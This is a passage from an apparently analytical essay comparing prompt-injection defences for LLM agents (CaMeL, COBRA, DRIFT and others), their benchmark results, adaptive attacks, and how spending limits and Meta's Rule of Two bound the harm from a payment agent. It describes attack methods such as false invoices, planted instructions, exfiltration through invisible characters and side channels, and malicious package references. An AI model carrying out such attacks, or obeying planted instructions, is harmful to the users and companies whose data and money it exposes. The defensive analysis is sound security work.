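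The difference appeared when Yin moved to AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 576 runs per set-up. The prompt, now combined with a keyword filter, let through 1.9% of attacks, against 4.3% for the undefended agent. The gate, combined with checks on arguments, let through three attacks, or 0.5%. All three changed the user's password, which the rule missed because it checked only recipient fields and a password change has none. Yin designed the classification that predicted the gate would do better, and the difference between 0.5% and 1.9% is only borderline significant. The three failures still show how structural defences tend to fail, through actions their rules don't cover.

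### The two attacks that beat LLMbda's agent

Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the agent used GPT-5.2 and the user had told it to follow a text file that contained the same false payment request. Each of the three models ran each of AgentDojo's 144 banking cases three times, so that attack worked in two of its three attempts with GPT-5.2.

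The headline rate, about 0.15%, averages this case with many that could not have succeeded. Garby and colleagues split the 144 cases in two. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a transfer when the user asked for a summary of transactions. Writing the plan before reading any data is enough to stop those attacks. In the other 47, the plan contains what the attacker needs, so only the data checks can stop the attack.

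Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 2 of 141 runs on these 47 cases, and the confidence interval for the success rate extends to 10%. Even for the models that blocked the attack in all 141 runs, the upper limit is 7.6%, because the three runs of each case are not independent.

The same 47 cases are a weak test of how much protection CaMeL's policies add, because the attacks rarely succeeded even with the policy checks off. They succeeded in none of 141 runs with GPT-5.2 and 3 of 141 with Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. The data attacks that Choi and colleagues wrote for AgentDojo succeeded 25.0% of the time against CaMeL's two models without policies. Both tests used the same environment, and the higher rate came from attacks written to change values.

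Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's evaluation, the one using hotel reviews and this same payment by file. CaMeL's threat model excludes the payment attack. Garby and colleagues argue that several independent systems fail on the same few cases because information-flow control cannot determine whether a document the user trusts is truthful. That explanation fits the design, but the systems were also tested on the same benchmark. A benchmark with more cases of this kind would show how large the gap is.

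### Scoring at the boundary

Zingrillo and colleagues score attacks in STEER-Bench at an earlier point than AgentDojo does. An attack succeeds when the targeted harmful action reaches the web or tool boundary and breaks the limits in force there, even if the attacker gains nothing further. The 89.5% success rate against plain isolation therefore includes actions that might not have led to a completed theft. Harm that stays within the limits, such as a refund for a false damage claim, does not count.

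Attack success rates can differ several-fold depending on which stage of an attack counts as success, so the same defence could look weak or strong. *AgentDrift* (2026) reports that in WASP, the web-agent benchmark, attackers diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases but achieved their full goal in at most 16%. *PACE* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing permissions on agents, does not pool attack success rates across benchmarks because their success functions measure different things. The 0% rates for COBRA and CaMeL are also measured on different scales.

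### Attackers who adapt

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and keeps revising the attack against it. Such tests overturned the earlier results for most of the model-level defences that Nasr and colleagues (2025) examined. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol for adaptive evaluation of designs that enforce security outside the model. Their attacker would optimise the planted text, fake a value's origin wherever outsiders can influence labels, persuade the user to endorse harmful actions, and probe for side channels. So far they have run only part of the protocol, and only against Progent.

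*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes CaMeL among the ten defences it tests. Its method starts by testing known injections against the defended agent. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then examines which ones worked, guesses what kind of defence is active, and writes a new version. This process repeats six times for each target, and the only feedback is how often each version succeeded.

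The method broke several defences that had looked strong. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate rose from 0.0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text, and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which plans in advance but uses a model to check changes. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models.

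This is the closest the evidence comes to an adaptive test of CaMeL, but it is limited. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running, so the test is weaker than Narisetty and colleagues' definition requires. The attack goals stay fixed, and the search mainly improves the wording. CaMeL's planner never reads that wording, so improving it can do little. Ma and colleagues likewise call CaMeL structurally immune to reworded injections, provided its policies are correct. Their search does not look for timing signals or policy gaps.

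Other attackers have tried parts of the problem:

| Attack on an isolation design | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|
| Rewording a planted instruction | Ma and colleagues' automated search against CaMeL |
| Changing a value | Choi and colleagues' 108 data attacks against CaMeL |
| Steering a branch | Foerster and colleagues' attacks on their own screen agent, and STEER-Bench, whose attacker knows COBRA's design but cannot adapt to the plan |
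| Leaking through side channels | Two demonstrations by CaMeL's designers, without a success rate |

None of these tests lets one attacker combine the methods and keep adjusting to the policy. A determined attacker would presumably do both, for example by using false data to reach a branch and then supplying an amount just under its limit.

### A zero from an agent that does nothing

AgentDyn tests agents on tasks that require them to change their plan after seeing a result. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this, so a defence can look good there by holding the agent to its first plan. Li and colleagues wrote 60 such tasks in shopping, code management and daily life. Each also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. Combined with 28 attack goals, the tasks give 560 test cases.

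| Defence, with GPT-4o | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL also scored zero in both columns with the other three models in the main results. An agent that completes no tasks may stop before it reaches the planted text, so its zero attack success doesn't show how well the tags and policies work. *DRIFT* (2025) had reported the same problem on a smaller scale. On the six open-ended AgentDojo tasks, the completion rate was 25.7% for the undefended agent, 17.8% for DRIFT and zero for CaMeL.

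The result probably overstates the problem in real deployments. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because many stopped to ask. This removes the user, whom CaMeL relies on when a policy blocks a call. All 60 tasks also need replanning, whereas a real workload would include some with a fixed sequence of steps. However, the attacks use AgentDojo's standard wording, which Li and colleagues describe as weak against the latest models.

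AgentDojo is too hard on defences in one respect. It plants an instruction in the main text of an honest owner's website, where an outsider could not normally write. AgentDyn corrects this by allowing planted text on a web page only in places such as an advertising banner.

### Who ran the tests

Most of these results come from people who designed one of the systems compared. The CaMeL, FIDES and COBRA teams each tested their own work, and Microsoft now distributes FIDES. Edoardo Debenedetti is the first author of both AgentDojo and CaMeL. Ilia Shumailov, who also helped design CaMeL, now works at the AI Sequrity Company and co-authored both the multi-CaMeL and COBRA papers. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the approach they tested and says the results guide its products.

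The two re-evaluations that found the greatest drawbacks to CaMeL, AgentDyn and AutoDojo, are not independent, because Ning Zhang, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Chaowei Xiao co-wrote both. Zhang and Xiao also helped design DRIFT and PIGuard, and all three helped design ROPE, another system in the AutoDojo comparison.

Some of the findings go against these interests, which makes them more credible. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed only 10% of AgentDyn's tasks with PIGuard in place. Ma and colleagues broke both PIGuard and DRIFT and ranked CaMeL above their own ROPE for overall effectiveness. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include a CaMeL designer, published the attack that gets past separate CaMeL agents. Garby and colleagues' reruns provide an outside measurement of the drawbacks of CaMeL's policies, although they were comparing CaMeL with a competing agent.

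## Which permissions the designs can justify

Before letting an agent send email or pay bills, an operator needs to know the most harm a successful attack could do. Isolation designs can in principle bound that harm, because they limit what the agent can do whatever its models have read. The operator can then examine the limit and decide whether to accept the worst case it allows. An attack success rate doesn't measure the worst case, since one success in a thousand attempts might do no harm or empty an account.

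This reasoning has two premises. The first is that the design confines the agent to a known set of runs, where a run is a sequence of tool calls with their arguments. The second is that an operator may grant a permission if the worst outcome in that set is tolerable. If both hold, the design justifies the permission. With R for the set of runs, L(r) for the loss from run r and T for the largest loss the operator will accept, the test is

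max L(r) ≤ T, taken over every r in R

The conclusion follows from the premises. The surviving attacks matter because they can make R larger, or L(r) worse, than the operator assumed.

### How large the set of runs is

Control-flow integrity fixes which calls a plan can make but leaves their arguments open. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that tidies a user's files and commits in advance to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Planted text could still make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, even though both commands seem harmless. For this agent, R includes every way of moving every file it can reach.

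Security policies shrink R by restricting arguments, for example by allowing email only to listed recipients. Wrong labels and loose policies enlarge it again, and what still limits the agent depends on what has failed:

| What has gone wrong | What still limits the agent |
|---|---|
| A document contains a false value, but the labels and policies are right | The calls in the plan, with any arguments the policies allow |
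| Untrusted text has reached the planner as a trusted request | Policy checks that don't depend on labels, such as a fixed list of payees |
| The policy has no rule for a harmful call | The tool's own checks and the limits on the account it uses |
| A malicious tool or program acts without the interpreter | The passwords, files and network connections within its reach |

The last row corresponds to what *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the blast radius, everything that one mistake or compromise can affect before someone must make a new authorisation decision. It includes services that will act on the agent's behalf, so a list of the tools named in the agent's prompt understates it. Adding a warning to the prompt doesn't reduce the blast radius.

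The first premise therefore holds for a different set in each row. An operator who calculates the worst case from the first row alone assumes that every label is correct and every policy is complete. Published tests give reasons to doubt both. Text that one agent passed to another added calls to the second agent's plan, and a gate that checked only recipients allowed password changes. Limits that hold in the lower rows are therefore more valuable. For example, a bank's spending limit still applies when the agent's labels are wrong, while a rule that relies on those labels fails.

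### What the worst outcome includes

The second premise depends on counting the whole loss. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that actions can be safe individually and dangerous together. It proposes nested limits, from a sandbox (a closed environment that restricts what the program can touch) through file and network restrictions to caps on call rate and spending. The operator therefore has to count losses over all the runs that can happen before somebody notices a problem, including retries and scheduled runs.

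Some of the loss also happens outside the agent, as when a user acts on a false summary. Tracking can't bound this loss, because it depends on what the user can do.

The person who bears the loss may not be the one who judged it tolerable. If a clinic's agent leaks a diagnosis, the patient suffers most of the harm, and the clinic can't restore the patient's privacy by refunding a fee. The second premise is easy to apply to a money limit only because money has a natural unit and most monetary losses can be repaid.

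### A daily limit on payments

Suppose the company that received the Northside invoice lets its agent pay saved payees without approval, up to 500 per payment and 20 payments a day. These figures are illustrative. The most the company can lose in a day is

500 × 20 = 10,000

and all of it goes to suppliers the company already knows. The limit holds whether the attacker alters an amount, invents an invoice or steers the agent into its payment branch. It needs enforcement by the bank or the payment service, because a limit that each run counts for itself would start again at zero with every retry.

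The total loss depends on how soon somebody checks. If a bookkeeper compares payments with orders every Friday evening, an attack that begins on Monday morning could cost 50,000 before anyone looks.

Who gains also matters. An outsider who raises Northside's invoice from 480 to 499 sends Northside an extra 19 and receives nothing, so few outsiders would bother, except to cause trouble. The company can ask for the money back or deduct it from the next bill.

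But if the attacker is a payee, such as a dishonest supplier, it could submit 20 false invoices for just under 500 and collect almost 10,000 in a day, with every payment going to a permitted destination. A daily limit of 1,000 for each payee would cut that to 1,000. The company would know the supplier's name and bank account, but it might still fail to recover the money if the supplier disputed the claim or went out of business.

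A list of saved payees protects the company only if the agent can't edit it. If the agent is also allowed to update suppliers' bank details, an email announcing a change of bank could lead it to put a stranger's account under Northside's name and send the 10,000 there. Changing a payee's details can do much more harm than paying one, so it should be a separate permission, and a person should confirm the change by calling the number already on file.

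The daily limit also creates a smaller problem. An attacker who gets the agent to make 20 trivial payments uses up the day's allowance, so genuine bills wait until the next day. The company then pays late fees, and possibly loses more if a supplier stops deliveries.

*Bounded Agents* gives a general form of such limits. For an agent p, it defines the largest set of resources that an attacker who has taken over the agent can affect as

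BR(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_used(p)}

Here S(p) is the agent's scope and R(S(p)) is the set of resources within that scope. At deployment, the infrastructure assigns each resource r a harm score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. The agent's harm budget is β_max(p), and β_used(p) is the part already used. The system updates the budget before each action executes.

If the 10,000 limit is scaled to a budget of 1, a payment of 480 uses 0.048. After the agent has paid out 9,600, only 0.04 remains, so the system refuses the 480 even though Northside is on the list. The paper also proves that an agent's set lies inside the set of the agent that delegated to it. A parent with two helpers should still check that both draw on one counter, since two separate counters of 10,000 would allow 20,000.

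The bound is only as reliable as the scores. Payments are easy to score, but deciding how many payments equal one leaked medical record is much harder. If someone underestimates that figure, the limit will be wrong even if the system enforces it perfectly.

### Permission by permission

For each common permission, the table lists the attack that still works when the models are isolated and the further condition that limits the harm.

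| Permission | Attack that survives | What bounds the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read public data | A page misleads the user, or its owner learns something from the agent's requests | No private data in the same session, and answers that show their sources |
| Read private data | Facts leak through links, errors or the number of requests | No outgoing requests after reading, and a cap on reruns |
| Send to fixed recipients | The attacker influences the body of the message | Recipients who may already read the data, and confirmation by another route of anything the message asks for |
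| Send to new recipients | The attacker supplies the address | Confirmation of the address through a separate route |
| Spend money | A false amount or a false reason to pay | Saved payees, limits on value and number, and a way to recover payments |
| Delete data | False data leads the agent to delete the wrong item | A copy that the agent cannot delete, and someone who notices the loss in time |
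| Run code | The code acts in ways the interpreter never checks | A sandbox without passwords or network access, and review before anyone uses the code elsewhere |

#### Reading

Reading public pages is the easiest permission to justify, provided the session holds nothing private. Every fetch sends a request, and the requested URL can contain data. The travel assistant in Meta's 2025 guidance on agent security may therefore visit only URLs from trusted sources, not URLs it constructs itself.

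Displaying an answer can also send data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe chatbots that leak a customer's information through a link the customer clicks, or an image that triggers a web request when the chat window loads it. An agent with private data can therefore leak it even without sending tools, unless the interface blocks outside images and checks links. With those routes closed, mainly the side channels remain. A cap on reruns limits how much they leak, but not enough to protect a yes-or-no fact.

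#### Sending

Fixing the recipient of an agent's messages limits who receives data, but a message can still persuade that person to do something harmful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating email inside an organisation as relatively safe. An attacker could use the agent to ask the user's colleague to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert, and the request would come from a trusted address. If the colleague also uses an agent, the message might contain an instruction for that agent.

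The email body can also hide data from the user. In another of their examples, the user replies to the attacker's own email, so the recipient is correct. Planted text makes the agent gather sensitive information and encode it in invisible characters, so a careful user who reads the draft sees nothing wrong and would probably let it through. A policy that compares the recipient with the permitted readers of every source would block this reply.

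Asking the user to confirm a new recipient helps only if the user checks the address against something the attacker didn't write, for example by looking in their own contact list or calling the recipient. A prompt that only repeats Bob's address from the meeting notes gives the user nothing to check it against.

#### Deleting

Deletion is tolerable when somebody can reverse it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses a case where a database was lost along with its backups, and the agent already held a credential that both systems accepted. It recommends keeping the means of recovery out of the failure's reach, so a backup protects against deletion by the agent only if the agent's credentials don't give access to it.

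Somebody also has to notice the loss in time to prevent harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that an email attacker may aim to hide information, for example by deleting an urgent message or moving it to a folder the user seldom opens. The message may be easy to restore, but if it warned of a fraudulent transfer, restoring it a week later does not undo the harm.

#### Running code

A sandbox can limit what a program does while it runs. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* attributes the fully automatic mode of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, to the guarantee its sandbox provides. That guarantee covers the agent's run but not what happens when its code is used later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that adds a reference to a malicious package in the code without installing the package itself. The developer's computer then reports that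 the package is missing, and the developer installs it.

The safest coding agent design in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* keeps the main model away from outside documentation. A quarantined model converts the documentation into a strict description of functions, with limits such as a maximum of 30 characters per name. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same name, wondered whether even a 30-character name might be enough to prompt the main model to do damage. The length limit matters less than whether the attacker chose the text that the main model reads, since the design has to let it read something.

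### How much different designers would allow

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include CaMeL's first author, would start by narrowing the agent's job. They consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while agents and defences both depend on current language models. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They recommend agents built for one application and describe six designs for them. Two of these are Willison's pair of models and CaMeL's plan in code. The other four are:

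- In the action-selector design, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password.
- In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of calls before it reads any outside data, as CaMeL does, but without writing a program.
- In map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and returns something very limited, such as whether the file is an invoice. A later step combines the answers, so a malicious file can get itself included in the batch but can't affect the others.
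- In context minimisation, the system turns a customer's request for a car quote into a database query and then discards the request, so the customer's wording can't argue for a discount when the model writes its reply.

These designs make R small enough to examine, but they don't all meet the guiding principle. The paper acknowledges that under plan-then-execute, an attacker can still rewrite the email that the agent sends to the user's boss. Whether that is a consequential action depends on what the boss does after reading it. The principle leaves operators to judge this for each tool, and the second premise of the permission argument requires the same judgement.

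Willison endorsed the trade-off and said it made the paper more credible, while admitting that limiting what agents can do is unpopular. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a company that ran agents internally for a year and reported that overly narrow permissions left them making decisions from partial information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. An operator can't simply refuse every permission, because an agent that can't see the purchase orders can't check an invoice against them.

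In a 2025 post, Willison called CaMeL the first credible mitigation he had seen that doesn't rely on adding more AI. He also repeated its designers' statement that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved". He considers catching 99% of attacks a failing grade for a filter, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. An attacker who gets past a filter can use every permission the agent has, while one who gets a false value past CaMeL's isolation is still constrained by the plan and the policies. CaMeL can therefore justify some permissions that a filter can't.

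#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that doesn't require anyone to estimate losses. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrusted inputs.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three within one session. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise it, or the system needs "another reliable means of validation". The rule extends Willison's earlier warning about the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication, which covered only data theft.

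Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. It can remove A by reading mail only from trusted senders, remove B by working in a test environment with no real data, or restrict C by sending only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change which of these properties it has during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

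In *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule but objected to its original diagram, which marked every pair of properties as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, as in an isolated sandbox. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram. A co-author of the rule also explained that it sets a minimum bar for preventing the worst results of prompt injection and isn't sufficient for security. Meta's text gives the example of a user who approves a warning without reading it, and presents the rule as a supplement to granting the least access a task needs.

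Ayzenberg's reply resolves the objection by making B very broad. The invoice agent reads a supplier's file, has access to the company's bank account and can make payments, so it has all three properties and needs supervision or validation for each payment. A match with the purchase order would plausibly count as reliable validation. The limit of 500 wouldn't, because it caps the loss without checking the invoice. A company that relies only on the limit when paying small bills has made a sensible decision about loss, but a strict reading of the rule doesn't allow it.

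CaMeL is also hard to classify because the result depends on its policy rather than on its two models. A CaMeL agent can have all three properties, but a policy that permits email only to trusted recipients restricts C in the way Meta accepts for its assistant. A CaMeL agent with an empty policy would fail the test.

The rule is also weak because it applies per session. A new session clears the model's context but not the agent's memory, so an operator who counts only live web pages and emails as untrusted inputs will miss content saved in earlier sessions.

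#### Tiers

Tallam and Miller propose sorting CaMeL's tool calls into three tiers so that the strictest checks apply only to the most serious actions.

| Tier | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Reading public data or internal data labelled as open, such as listing calendar events | A basic check of where the data came from |
| Yellow | Changes within the user's own environment, such as moving a file to a shared folder | A light confirmation if any argument is untrusted |
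| Red | Irreversible or outwardly visible actions, such as emails and bank transfers | Full capability checks and multi-factor approval |

This fits the permission argument better than one rule for every call, since the check gets stricter as the possible loss grows. Some placements are doubtful, though. Moving a file to a shared folder is easy to reverse, but colleagues who read the file in the meantime will still know its contents. All bank transfers get the same treatment, although almost any company could tolerate the worst outcome of a payment of 5.

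Multi-factor approval, such as a code sent to the user's phone, proves that the right person approved a payment, but it doesn't help them notice that 4,800 should have been 480. To limit the loss, the second route has to include information about the payment itself, for example by showing the payee and amount alongside the purchase order.

Tallam and Miller haven't tested the tiers with CaMeL. They write that in large evaluations, similar schemes kept over 90% of legitimate work going while blocking every simulated attack, but they cite a guide from NIST, the US standards institute, to defining and planning such access control. Their figure is therefore not evidence that CaMeL would complete more tasks with tiers.

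### Clerks and unprotected agents fail too

One objection is that the worst-case test is too strict. Companies let clerks pay invoices, even though some clerks would pay 4,800 without checking. Experienced security researchers fall for phishing emails. Employers don't ask whether the worst thing a clerk could do is tolerable, and if they did, they would never hire one. On this view, an operator should compare the agent's expected losses with those of the person or software it replaces.

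The objection is correct that the worst case alone can't always determine whether to grant a permission. With the same tools and credentials, an isolated agent also offers an attacker fewer ways in than an unprotected one, so an operator who already runs an unprotected agent has a good reason to isolate it. Whether isolation justifies adding a permission, such as making payments, is a separate question, because the alternative is an agent that can't make payments at all. Willison similarly worries that layered defences can give people a false sense of security.

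Calculating expected loss also requires the probability of a successful attack, and the published tests don't measure it for an attacker who combines the surviving attacks. Until somebody does, the operator will know a payment agent's limits much better than the chance that somebody will exploit the agent.

Software also fails differently from people. Suppose a clerk overlooks one false invoice in ten. A dishonest supplier who sends 20 false invoices for 500 each can expect about two payments, worth 1,000 in total, and the clerk will probably spot one of the others and investigate. An agent that pays any invoice up to 500 from a saved supplier will pay all 20. It will also pay the same invoices tomorrow, and so will the agent at every other company that uses it with the same rule. An average failure rate doesn't show that the agent's failures happen together, while the clerk's are mostly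 isolated.

Agents also differ from human workers in accountability. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company's long-term goal is for users to trust its browser agent as they would their most trustworthy and security-aware colleague. Willison replied that he would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing his trust. A program faces no such consequences, so something else has to replace the threat of dismissal or prosecution that helps keep a clerk honest.

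Companies don't rely on that threat alone. They also set spending limits for staff, require a second signature on large payments and stop the person who approves an invoice from also adding the supplier. The same controls keep the worst damage a payment agent could do tolerable, and an operator who already has them for clerks can apply them to the agent with little extra work. The agent's limits should probably be lower than a clerk's at first, since a clerk who receives 20 invoices from Northside in one morning is likely to ask somebody about them.
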